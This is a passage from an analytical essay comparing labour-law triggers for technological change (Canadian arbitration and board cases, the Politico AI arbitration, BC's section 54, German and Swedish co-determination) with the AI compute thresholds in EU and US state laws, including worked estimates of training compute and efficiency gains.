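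The dispatchers had lost some control over their work, though Peirce mentions no layoffs. He thought the case typical of decisions in which arbitrators considered whether people kept their jobs and gave little weight to what the jobs were like. The board may well have been right that this change was small. But a job can lose one duty after another, and if a clause has arbitrators assess each change separately, they may find every one minimal.

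New technology can also make a job harder. The Manitoba Museum of Man and Nature gave an executive secretary an IBM word processor, and she began doing work that had not been possible before. She asked for a higher job classification. Management admitted that her duties had grown somewhat but argued that they were still basically secretarial, and in 1986 the arbitration board agreed. It compared her new duties with those of people in higher-ranked positions. Comparing them with her own earlier duties would have shown a bigger change, but job classifications weren't designed to measure that.

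The union at a British Columbia newspaper said that a new computer had eliminated the supervisory duties of the woman in charge of the accounting machines. The provincial board still refused in 1985 to bring her into the bargaining unit.

### The Politico case

Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. The contract's article on AI had two triggers. The first, which covered effects on staff, required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduced AI tools that could lead to layoffs or that would "materially and substantively impact" the journalists' duties. That wording comes from the union's chair, Ariel Wittenberg, quoted in *Politico, E&E News union gear up for AI fight* (Roush, 2025).

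The second trigger applied when Politico or its employees used AI to help with newsgathering, "such as the collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information", according to MediaPost's *AI Fail*. Such use had to comply with the company's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight". The trigger applied regardless of the effect on staff, so the union did not have to show that the effect was large or that AI was its main cause.

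Politico then launched two AI products. One wrote live summaries of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited the journalists' work. Semafor's *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* describes staff complaints about the Report-Builder's output, which described lobbying by a basket-weavers' guild that doesn't exist.

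The union took the company to arbitration, with a hearing on 11 July 2025. Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, testified for management. Asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles, he said he would not, because the information did "not reflect reality". But he argued that the newsroom's standards didn't apply to the tool because it was "outside the newsroom", since product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*, reproduces this testimony from the news site Nieman Lab, which had obtained the transcript.

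Half of that argument is circular. The contract required human oversight, and management argued that the requirement didn't apply because there was no human review. If that reasoning succeeded, an employer could escape the duty by failing to perform it. The other half, about who built the tool, fits badly with a clause that covered use by "Politico or its employees", not just by the newsroom. Still, a report that a subscriber orders from an archive isn't obviously newsgathering, and MediaPost's columnist thought Schatz's distinction between a report and an article "sounds right".

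The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a press release from NewsGuild, the journalists' national union, he found that Politico had posted the summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing and had not corrected their errors. He found that nobody had edited the subscribers' reports either. MediaPost reports instead that editors did have control over the summaries but could barely keep up with the tool.

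Management also argued that the summaries were not newsgathering, according to TokenRing's *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025). TokenRing sells AI software and its article reads like marketing, so it is a weak source, but it quotes the arbitrator as finding it "difficult to imagine a more literal example of newsgathering" than capturing a live feed to summarise and publish it. Swan had read a disputed word in the way that left management freer, whereas this arbitrator chose the reading that covered the new technology. The clause made that easier because it introduced its examples of newsgathering with "such as", which suggests that the list isn't complete.

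He also found that the company had failed to give the required notice and to bargain, which means the first trigger applied too. NewsGuild reports no layoffs and doesn't explain how he decided that the tools affected job duties enough to meet it. The union's lawyer argued that journalists' reputations and ability to do their jobs depend on the integrity of what their employer publishes. If the arbitrator accepted that, he took a much broader view of working conditions than the Pacific Western board did.

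The second trigger, for falling journalistic standards, probably matters more for anyone designing rules. The most visible harm was to readers, who got false information, and a clause limited to job losses would not have covered it. The union had asked for protection against both harms, and the contract gave each its own trigger, so neither had to serve as a proxy for the other.

The process was slow. The dispute was about 60 days' notice, but the ruling came 15 months after the union filed its first grievances in August 2024. The two sides then negotiated over the remedy for several more months. The arbitrator had not ordered a shutdown, but in 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

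Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision. They also wrote that technology companies were competing for Politico's readers, that "we must adapt quickly" and that the company did not plan on "being left behind" (statement printed in full in Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*).

### What employers have against broad clauses

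Swan rejected Blouin's reading of the postal contract partly because, he wrote, it would mean "opening up virtually every aspect of the Management of the Post Office" to challenge under the technological-change clause. He also thought that detaching the clause from any change in technology would trivialise it.

He had a point. If the clause covered any change in work methods that affected one employee, a supervisor would have to give 120 days' notice before moving a single clerk to a different sorting routine. Post offices make changes like that all the time. Managers would either stop making them or start ignoring the clause, and the union would have to find the few notices that mattered among many that didn't.

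But Swan could have taken a position between Beatty's reading and a clause that covered everything, by treating the reprogramming of a sorting machine as a change to the equipment. The phantom codes would then have counted, while a new shift pattern or a different sorting routine would not. Canada's federal contract has since taken roughly this approach, and now covers software but keeps the joint test.

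Employers also worry about what an arbitrator may order. In May 2020 the railway company Canadian National closed three repair shops in Winnipeg and contracted out the work. The law firm Lawyers for Employers summarizes the ruling in *Arbitration Ruling Orders CN to Reinvest in Transcona Wheel Shop*. The arbitrator found that the company had not properly notified its workers or consulted their union. In March 2026 the arbitrator ordered the company to reinvest in the wheel shop, restore production to at least its earlier level, hire at least 20 more union members and bring 85% of the locomotive work back in-house.

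The firm called these remedies "unusually intrusive" and warned clients about arbitrators who "redesign the business after the fact". Six years after the closure, the company had to rebuild an operation it had decided it didn't need. The case involved no new technology, and the union didn't have to prove any. The union's rights to notice and consultation depended on what the company did with the work, so the company couldn't defend itself by disputing whether the technology had changed.

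Another objection is that nobody knows enough about AI to write good terms. Management at ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, has refused to put explicit AI guarantees in its union contract. "It's just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up," a representative named Evans told the Columbia Journalism Review, citing this as a reason to be cautious about commitments in a multi-year contract.

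This is a good argument against detailed rules about particular tools, which can become outdated as quickly as the American law on digital audio tape did. It is weaker against a duty to give notice, because an employer can promise to tell the union about a new tool without knowing what it will be. ProPublica has promised its union that it won't use AI to make digital replicas of employees' work. That promise names a harm and would cover any technology that caused it, but the union may find the promise hard to enforce if it isn't in the contract.

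### Disputes that end without an award

In April 2020 the government of Manitoba asked public bodies to cut spending during the pandemic, and the utility Manitoba Hydro promised to save $86.2 million. Hydro asked four unions to accept three unpaid days off, and three agreed. The fourth, which represented about 220 gas workers, did not, and Hydro sent temporary layoff notices to ten of that union's members and to nobody else. One was Dennis Szmerski, who repaired gas meters and was out of work for 15 weeks. Graham set out these facts in *Unifor Local 681 and Manitoba Hydro*, when he arbitrated the resulting grievance.

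The contract's layoff article covered employees laid off "because of lack of work", and Hydro had acted to save money, so the parties could argue about whether the cause condition was met even though no technology was involved. Members of the other three unions lost pay because of the same savings plan, but their unions had settled and had no layoffs to contest. Someone who studied only arbitration awards would find one dispute here instead of four.

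Hydro also tried to keep its discussions with the unions out of evidence by invoking settlement privilege, a legal rule that protects talks aimed at resolving a dispute. The rule makes people more willing to negotiate, but where it applies, the award won't show what each side offered or how strong it thought its case was.

Many of the older awards are hard to find. Peirce marked the decisions on both Toronto libraries, Manitoba Pool and the Manitoba Museum as unpublished. For five others, including Reichold and Pacific Western, he cited a 1983 paper by Katherine McGuire for the Canadian Labour Congress. The Congress wanted stronger laws, so it had reason to pick cases that workers had lost, although one of the five was the union's victory at Canadian Newspapers.

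The awards are therefore good evidence of what effect a particular wording can have, but they don't reliably show how often it has that effect. The phantom codes decision alone shows that a clause about equipment can fail to cover a change in software, but it doesn't show how common this was among groups of workers.

A survey of about 1,000 workplaces gives some idea of how much the awards leave out. According to Peirce, 80% of the unionised workplaces had introduced new technology in the previous five years, but only 46% had negotiated over it. At some of the others, the workers may have been happy with the change, or the union may not have thought to object. An employer that gave proper notice and retrained everyone, as the clauses were meant to ensure, would also have left no award.

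## Narrow and broad labour laws compared by results

The records of Canada's labour boards come closer than arbitration awards to showing how often a particular wording fails. Four governments passed laws on technological change in 1972 and 1973, and British Columbia's was much broader than the federal, Manitoba and Saskatchewan laws. Unions used these laws in the same country over the same period, so comparing the results provides a rough natural experiment.

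### The four laws

The three narrower laws required employers to give the union 90 days' notice of a technological change likely to affect "a significant number" of employees. Parliament raised this to 120 days for federal workplaces in 1984. Notice could let the union reopen a contract that was otherwise fixed until it expired. Under the federal law, the union needed the labour board's permission. In Saskatchewan, it had 30 days to demand bargaining, and the employer had to delay the change unless the board excused it. In Manitoba, a demand to renegotiate could end the existing contract after 90 days.

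All three laws also let employers and unions opt out. Manitoba's opt-outs resembled the federal ones, while Saskatchewan allowed an opt-out only if the contract had its own procedure for negotiating and settling disputes over technology. One federal opt-out covers contracts that waive the law and offer affected workers some help instead. It sets no minimum for that help, so a few days of retraining might be enough. Peirce reports that Marc Lapointe, who chaired the federal board, suggested the opt-outs were one reason unions brought so few cases.

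British Columbia had no opt-out. Every union contract had to include a way of settling disputes over technological change, by arbitration or otherwise, and if a contract had none, the labour minister could prescribe one. When a change affected a significant number of employees, an arbitration board could order remedies for them or order the two sides to renegotiate. If it ordered renegotiation, the usual ban on striking during a contract no longer applied. The definition of technological change was also broader. Peirce compares it to Blouin's reading of the postal contract, under which any one of the listed conditions was enough.

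| Law | What counted as technological change | Opt-out | Applications to the board | Decided for the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | New equipment and a related change in how the work is done | Yes | About 25 | 1 |
| Manitoba | Much the same | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Saskatchewan | Much the same | Only if the contract had its own dispute procedure | 17 | 0 |
| British Columbia | Any one of the listed conditions | No | 9 | 4 |

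Peirce got most of these figures from the boards' own staff, and they run to the mid-1980s. The federal board received about a dozen applications from 1973 to 1981 and 13 more after that. It gave no written reasons for rejecting one until 1981, in a case about Ottawa's transit system, so for eight years unions had little evidence of how the board interpreted the law. It rejected applications, sometimes without a hearing, because they were late, the employer hadn't made the change, or the board found no technological change. It accepted only one application, Prince Rupert Grain, which brought the union nothing tangible.

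In Saskatchewan, unions withdrew five of their applications and the board rejected the other twelve, four of them because the change affected too few employees.

### What the broader law reached

Eurocan Pulp & Paper closed a woodmill that had been making its wood chips. British Columbia's board held that the closure was a technological change, and in 1983 also held that the company could not use a contract to escape the law. In the Prince George case of 1971, before the law existed, arbitrators in the same province had found no change in technology when a mill stopped chipping its own logs. These two cases are about the closest match in the record, but they involved different contracts and different decision-makers, so the law may not account for all of the difference in outcome.

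The Tahsis case extended the idea of technological change much further. Some of the company's employees both worked in production and loaded ships. Their contract let them refuse to load deep-sea barges, which wasn't part of their normal work, without the refusal counting as a strike. They had twice agreed to handle barges under one-off deals, but in 1977 talks over a third deal broke down and they refused for 11 days. The company retaliated by giving them no production shifts, and an arbitrator ordered it to pay them for the 11 days. In 1979 the board sided with the union. It reasoned that a right to refuse new tasks was a kind of technological-change provision, and that such provisions were the one exception to the ban on strikes during a contract.

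The barges involved no new technology. The board warned that the case should not be a precedent for the wider meaning of "strike", so it seems to have been uneasy about how far it had gone.

Arbitrators in the province also assessed the number of layoffs differently. In 1977 the City of Port Moody laid off two boat-ramp attendants, and an arbitration board called this significant because it eliminated a portion of the bargaining unit, the group of employees the union represented. At Manitoba Pool Elevators, the federal board instead compared the lost clerical jobs with the whole workforce under the contract. Saskatchewan's law did not allow the Port Moody approach. Even in a firm with two to nine employees, at least two had to be laid off, so the loss of one job never counted.

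Peirce thought that even unions that won their cases usually got "too little, too late", because back pay or a place on a seniority list gives workers no say in how an employer introduces a machine.

### Clauses in contracts

A law can also work without anyone going to a board if it leads employers to put protections in their contracts, but there is little sign that this happened. Among agreements covering 500 or more workers, Peirce found that the share with a clause on advance notice or consultation rose only from 27.4% in 1972 to 28.5% in 1978, and the share of workers covered by one fell slightly, from 35.5% to 34.9%. By 1985, 37.7% of the agreements had such a clause, but much of the growth came well after the laws.

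On average, each of seven types of clause, including notice, retraining, job guarantees and limits on contracting out, appeared in 21.8% of agreements. The average was lower for smaller agreements, at about 13%.

Comparing jurisdictions doesn't suggest that the laws made notice clauses more common either. Among those with a law, the clauses were in 65% of large agreements in Manitoba, 54% in British Columbia, 52% federally and only 28% in Saskatchewan. Newfoundland and Nova Scotia had no law, yet the clauses were in 53% and 52% of their large agreements. Pulp and paper had by far the most clauses of any industry, and nearly all of them were older than the laws.

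These figures may understate what British Columbia's law achieved, because the dispute procedure it required was not one of the seven clauses. Still, they suggest that none of the four laws did much to spread ordinary protections such as retraining and job guarantees.

Such clauses were scarce partly because some unions didn't ask for them. Three-quarters of the workplaces in Peirce's survey had introduced new technology, but fewer than half of the unionised ones had negotiated over it. When unions did ask for a clause, they often got it, winning notice in 19 of 31 attempts, retraining in 15 of 26, and job or income security in 11 of 22.

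### Luck, strong unions and quiet settlements

Nine applications is a small number, so British Columbia's better results might be luck. Suppose the wording of the laws made no difference, and the five successes fell at random among the 51 applications. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance that at least four of the five would fall among British Columbia's nine is

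[C(9,4) × 42 + C(9,5)] / C(51,5) = 5,418 / 2,349,060 ≈ 0.0023,

or about 1 in 430. Leaving out Tahsis, which was an odd case, makes it about 1 in 95. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, although the calculation can't tell us whether the wording was responsible or something else about the province.

Union strength is a more serious rival explanation. In 1983, union density (the share of workers in unions) was 45.6% in British Columbia, well above the national rate. That figure comes from *Recommendations for Amendments to the Labour Relations Code* (Fleming, Banister and Dong, 2018), the report of a panel appointed by the province's labour minister. Peirce found a correlation of 0.82 between a province's union density and how common technological-change clauses were. This fits Newfoundland and Quebec, which had strong unions and many clauses but no law.

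Strong unions can presumably also afford better lawyers and choose their cases more carefully. But union strength doesn't explain the reasons boards gave. Four Saskatchewan applications failed because of a numerical test that British Columbia didn't have, and better lawyers could not have changed the number of people affected.

British Columbia may also have had a more sympathetic board. Fleming and colleagues describe how the 1973 Code gave the new board broad authority to make policy and encouraged it to solve problems through mediation. Paul Weiler, a leading labour lawyer who regarded collective bargaining as the most important way of giving workers a voice, helped create the Code and run it. The same board might have been generous under narrower wording. The Peirce figures don't isolate the effect of the wording, because the province changed its wording and its board together.

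Settlements are the hardest thing to allow for. Manitoba's count of zero could mean that unions thought the law was useless, or that it worked so well that nobody needed the board. The second reading has some support, since nearly two-thirds of the province's large agreements had notice clauses, and disputes about notice could go to arbitration instead. In British Columbia, too, many disputes probably went to arbitrators, whose decisions nobody had counted. Even a count of those decisions could miss many disputes. According to recent figures from Fleming and colleagues, about 75% of applications to the province's fast-track arbitration system end without an arbitration.

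The direction of this bias is unclear. Unions under a narrow law may have filed only their strongest cases, in which case the true gap is larger than the counted one. Or federal employers may have conceded the strong cases and left the weak ones for the board.

The broader law seems to have made a real difference to the few disputes that reached a board, but the evidence that it helped workers more generally is much weaker.

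### A trigger without technology

British Columbia's legislature had passed the 1973 Code unanimously, but a later government replaced it in 1987 without consulting unions or employers. Unions boycotted the new labour council until 1991. Peirce, writing as the 1987 bill came out, noted that its definition of technological change excluded "normal layoffs" caused by a decrease in the amount of work to be done. New machines often reduce the work left for people, so he expected it to become almost impossible to separate these layoffs from those caused by technological change.

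Section 54 of the present Labour Relations Code dates from 1992, when a new government reformed the law again. It applies when an employer introduces or plans any "measure, policy, practice or change" that affects the job security or working conditions of a significant number of the employees under a union contract. The employer must give the union 60 days' notice, and the two sides must then meet in good faith and try to agree on an adjustment plan. The plan can cover alternatives to the change, retraining, severance pay and early retirement. An agreed plan is enforceable like the rest of the contract.

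The section is an effect-based trigger that doesn't mention technology, although it keeps the old requirement about numbers. The board has applied it to many events that would fail a test requiring new equipment. In *Canadian Union of Public Employees, Local 7000 v. British Columbia* (2024), the Supreme Court of British Columbia quoted the board's list of examples, which includes a closure at a university, the contracting out of work at a newspaper company and at a care home, and a coal company's indefinite layoff of more than 100 people.

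The court case was about vaccination. The company that runs SkyTrain, Vancouver's automated railway, announced on 8 October 2021 that all employees had to be fully vaccinated against COVID-19 by 29 November. Anyone who wasn't could not work and might face further consequences. The union, with about 1,000 members there, complained that the company had not given 60 days' notice. A panel of the board agreed. It noted that no earlier decision had treated a workplace policy alone as enough to trigger section 54. But it thought this policy was different from a rule about protective equipment, because it required a medical procedure that some employees would fundamentally oppose and its purpose was to remove those who didn't comply.

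In August 2022 a second panel reversed that decision by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the wording of section 54 was "broad enough" to include any employer policy. But it pointed out that the board had always applied the section to structural changes, such as closures and restructuring, and that the section had replaced rules on technological change, which also concerned structural changes. It saw the vaccination rule as governing individual behaviour, like a requirement to wear safety equipment. The dissenting member thought the rule was exactly the kind of change an employer should have to discuss with a union.

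The court let the majority's decision stand without necessarily agreeing with it. Judges in British Columbia can overturn the labour board on such questions only if its decision is "patently unreasonable", which in practice means that no rational line of reasoning supports it.

The legislature had removed the words "technological change" three decades earlier, but the majority still used them to decide the scope of the new wording. It had a practical reason, because if every workplace policy needed 60 days' notice, an employer could not quickly introduce a rule against harassment or new protective equipment. Swan had a similar worry in the phantom codes case. When a broad trigger replaces a narrow one and would cover nearly everything if read literally, interpreters have a strong incentive to limit it, and they may well base the limit on the history of the old rule.

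Young Anderson's *Labour Board Clarifies Temporary Layoff Notice Obligations* (2020) reports that Tolko Industries temporarily laid off many employees without 60 days' notice. The board first found a breach of section 54, then reversed itself. If indefinite layoffs require notice and temporary ones often don't, employers have a reason to call a layoff temporary for as long as they plausibly can.

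### A duty to talk

Section 54 covers more than the old law did but requires less, as another case involving Tolko shows. In April 2023 the company gave notice of a change at its Soda Creek sawmill and met the union more than once about an adjustment plan. It wanted a clause allowing it to assign workers from Soda Creek and a second mill, Lakeview, to either site. The union, which represented the two groups separately, objected, and the two sides never agreed on a plan. The board dismissed the union's complaint in 2024, according to Mondaq's *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*. The company had to meet in good faith and consider the union's view, but it did not have to agree to any part of a plan.

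Fleming and colleagues had already called the process inadequate in 2018, because nothing happened if the talks failed. Unions wanted the right to go to interest arbitration, in which an arbitrator sets new terms instead of interpreting existing ones. The panel preferred to help the parties reach their own agreement, so it recommended a mediator. The government broadly followed this advice, and either side can now ask for a mediator (Mondaq, *BC Employers Take Note*), who can recommend a plan but can't impose one. In 2024 the province's union federation proposed going further, by requiring employers to negotiate adjustment plans and setting up a commission on AI and automation (BCFED, 2024).

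The 1973 law had a narrower trigger than Section 54 but stronger consequences. An arbitration board could order a remedy or free the union to strike, whereas Section 54 mostly requires discussion. It's hard to know whether legislators intended this trade, but it makes political sense, since employers will fight a broad rule less if it is easy to comply with. The same could easily happen with AI rules. A law that covered nearly every model might pass if it only required a report, and the number of models covered would then be a poor measure of the protection it gave.

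Duties that are easy to meet still have some value. A union that gets 60 days' notice of a closure can look for alternatives, talk to the press or prepare its members, none of which it can do if it learns of the closure on the day.

### The federal law today

Parliament has left the federal definition largely unchanged. The Government of Canada's current text still requires both new "equipment or material" and a directly related change in how the employer carries on its work. It doesn't mention software, although the government's contract with its clerical staff now does. Suppose a bank switches on an AI feature in a program it has used for years and then needs fewer people to answer customers' letters. The union would first have to argue that a feature of an old program is equipment or material of a different kind. Under section 54, the union could skip that step and base its case on the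 lost jobs.

An employer that has to give notice must state the nature and date of the change, roughly how many employees it will affect and what it will probably do to their jobs. If the union asks, the employer must also name the employees likely to be affected first and explain the reasons for the change. This information would be useful in disputes over AI if the definition covered them.

Canada's federal government consulted on its labour law in April and May 2026, asking more than 60 questions. Unifor, the country's largest private-sector union, complained in its submission, *Employment and Social Development Canada’s consultation* (2026), that the questions dealt with AI only as a matter of training. Unifor wants unions to have continuing access to information about automation, including the tools that employers use to manage people. It also proposes requiring employers who extend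 a tool beyond its stated purpose to disclose this and consult the union.

That last idea addresses a weakness in rules that apply only when something new is introduced. An employer might introduce software to schedule shifts and later use it to decide whom to dismiss. A rule about introducing equipment would probably not cover that change, because the software is already in the workplace, but Unifor's trigger would. The drawback is that someone has to write down a tool's purpose precisely enough to tell when its use has gone beyond it.

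### Works councils and the Swedish duty

In West Germany, employers shared many decisions other than those on pay with works councils, which represent both union and non-union employees at a workplace. Councils didn't have to prove that a technological change had occurred to have this role. Peirce, drawing on an article by the industrial relations scholar Roy Adams, reports that councils and employers negotiated about 6,240 agreements from 1970 to 1979, and only 70 of them, slightly over 1%, needed mediation or arbitration. In coal and metalworking, employers consulted workers extensively during massive technological changes in the 1970s, and the changes caused little disruption.

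The 1% figure is impressive, but it counts only agreements, so it leaves out any matter on which the two sides never reached one. It also doesn't measure how good the terms were for workers. Arbitration may still have been important despite the low number, since both sides may have settled because they knew that an outsider could decide for them, a pressure that section 54 lacks.

Adams and Peirce wanted Canada to adopt a smaller version, with committees that dealt only with technological change. Peirce suggested them for every workplace with 50 or more workers, unionised or not, with equal numbers from each side and quick arbitration if the two sides could not agree. More than half of Canadian workers had no union, so even a perfectly worded clause in a union contract would not have covered them. Canada already had joint committees on health and safety, which Adams thought worked without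 much abuse. But a committee for technological change would still need some definition of the term, and Peirce seems to have wanted a very broad one, since he proposed to include contracting out, electronic monitoring and health risks from computer screens.

The one trigger in German law that mentions technology is in the Works Constitution Act, which gives works councils a right to share decisions on technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Read literally, this would cover a surveillance camera but not a word processor that happens to log who typed what. Germany's Federal Labour Court has long read it to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers much ordinary office software. British Columbia's board, by contrast, interpreted a broad word narrowly.

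Even the broad reading doesn't cover every use of AI at work. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees using ChatGPT. The employees used it in a web browser through private accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did with it or use it to monitor them. The decision makes sense if the rule's purpose is to limit surveillance. But the rule wouldn't help a council worried about AI replacing jobs or giving employees bad information, because it was written for a different harm.

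Sweden's Co-determination Act of 1976 requires an employer with a collective agreement to start negotiations with the union before deciding on any major change to its activities, whether or not the change involves technology. The employer can still go ahead if the talks fail, so in this respect the duty is no stronger than section 54. But the timing is better for workers, because section 54 counts its 60 days back from the date a change takes effect, and an employer may have signed the contracts and bought the machines before those 60 days begin.

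## What compute thresholds catch and miss: the measurements

Labour boards argued for years over whether a change was "significant" or "technological", and no employer could calculate the answer beforehand. A compute threshold is a number, so researchers can estimate which models exceed it, which capable models fall below it, and how quickly both groups change.

### The figures in force

In December 2026 the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois have all chosen 10²⁶.

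| Law | Threshold | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Law since September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |

The European Parliament adopted amendments to the EU's AI Act in June 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and mostly a way of buying time. In July, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), still gave the EU's compute threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its global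 turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The rewritten version defines a frontier model in the same words as California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

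The United States has no federal statute of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in 2023, also at 10²⁶, and President Trump revoked it on taking office. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no compute threshold. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers take part voluntarily. The same month, two members of Congress proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

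Biden's order had a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained on DNA or RNA sequences. The state laws have no such threshold and cover only "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on virus genomes would seem to fail all three conditions, however much compute its developer used.

### Counting a training run

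A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would take

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just under the EU's threshold. About 11% more text would take it over.

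The other method calculates compute from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that speed in practice. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer knows all these quantities, but outsiders often have to guess some of them.

There is also some disagreement about which compute to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) noted that there was no standard method for counting it and that most estimates covered only the last run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The EU counts the compute used for everything a developer does before release to make the model more capable, including generating artificial training text with another model. California and New York count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other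 material modifications", but don't mention artificial text.

Whether the compute used to generate artificial training text counts towards a threshold can decide whether a rule applies. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about 25% as much compute as was budgeted for pre-training, an unusually large share. If a developer used 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and a further quarter of that to generate artificial text, the total would be 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would exceed the EU's threshold only if the compute used to generate the text were counted.

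### A small amount of the right training

After pre-training, many developers now give a model reasoning training, which teaches it to work through problems at length before answering. In a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had been through reasoning training. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on difficult competition mathematics. Epoch thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference.

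These are partly guesses, since OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures and may not have built o1 on GPT-4o. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of more training from the effect of more compute per answer, since o1-high had both.

If the guesses are right, an improvement that nearly doubled a mathematics score had no legal effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, and adding 10% brings that to about 4.2 × 10²⁵. Both figures are above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

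Some strong models of 2025 seem to fall below even the EU figure. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning models that January. Their base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch estimates that the reasoning training for one version, R1-Zero, used a fifth as much compute as the pre-training, which brings the total to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. During the reasoning training, R1-Zero's score on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%.

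Another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The same arithmetic puts its pre-training compute at about 3 × 10²⁴ (32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens). This excludes the compute Moonshot used to generate training material, which the EU would count, but that compute would have to be more than double the pre-training compute to bring K2's total to 10²⁵.

Reasoning training also complicates rules about who is responsible for a modified model. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. R1-Zero's reasoning training used about a fifth as much compute as the original training. If another company had done that work on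 DeepSeek's base model, it probably would not have taken on those duties, even though the work transformed what the model could do. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission might decide otherwise.

The problem may partly correct itself. Epoch found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. Growth that fast can't last long, but even one more tenfold increase would make a stage that used 10% of the pre-training compute as large as pre-training itself. Laws that count reinforcement learning would then include that added compute in their totals. They would still count every operation equally, even though Epoch's main finding is that some operations add far more ability than others.

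### The same ability for less compute

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from a smaller training run. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ / *r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. With *r* = 3, it will take 10²⁵ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, after three years.

Pistillo and colleagues cite a somewhat slower estimate. In image classification and language models, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. That research dates from before reasoning training became common, so the current rate may well be higher. The last row of the table shows what a faster rate would do and isn't a measurement.

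| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same ability after one year | After three years | Time for an ability to go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |
| 5-fold | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 × 10²² | 1.4 years |

So even at the slowest of these rates, by mid-2029 a model could match the abilities of one that barely meets California's threshold today and still fall below the EU's much lower threshold.

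If legislators want a fixed threshold to keep covering models with a particular level of ability, they have to lower it as efficiency improves. If they want it to cover only the most advanced models, they have to raise it as the largest training runs grow. At the nine-month rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train when the EU adopted its Act in June 2024 takes about 10²⁴ in December 2026. If the compute in leading models has kept growing four- or fivefold a year, a threshold that kept pace with them would now be between 3 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, several hundred times higher than one that tracked ability. The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ is therefore poorly suited to either purpose.

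An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That threshold would have fallen automatically as training became more efficient. But developers would have had to predict a model's test scores to know whether the law applied, and the final bill used fixed compute and cost figures instead.

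### Paying when the model runs

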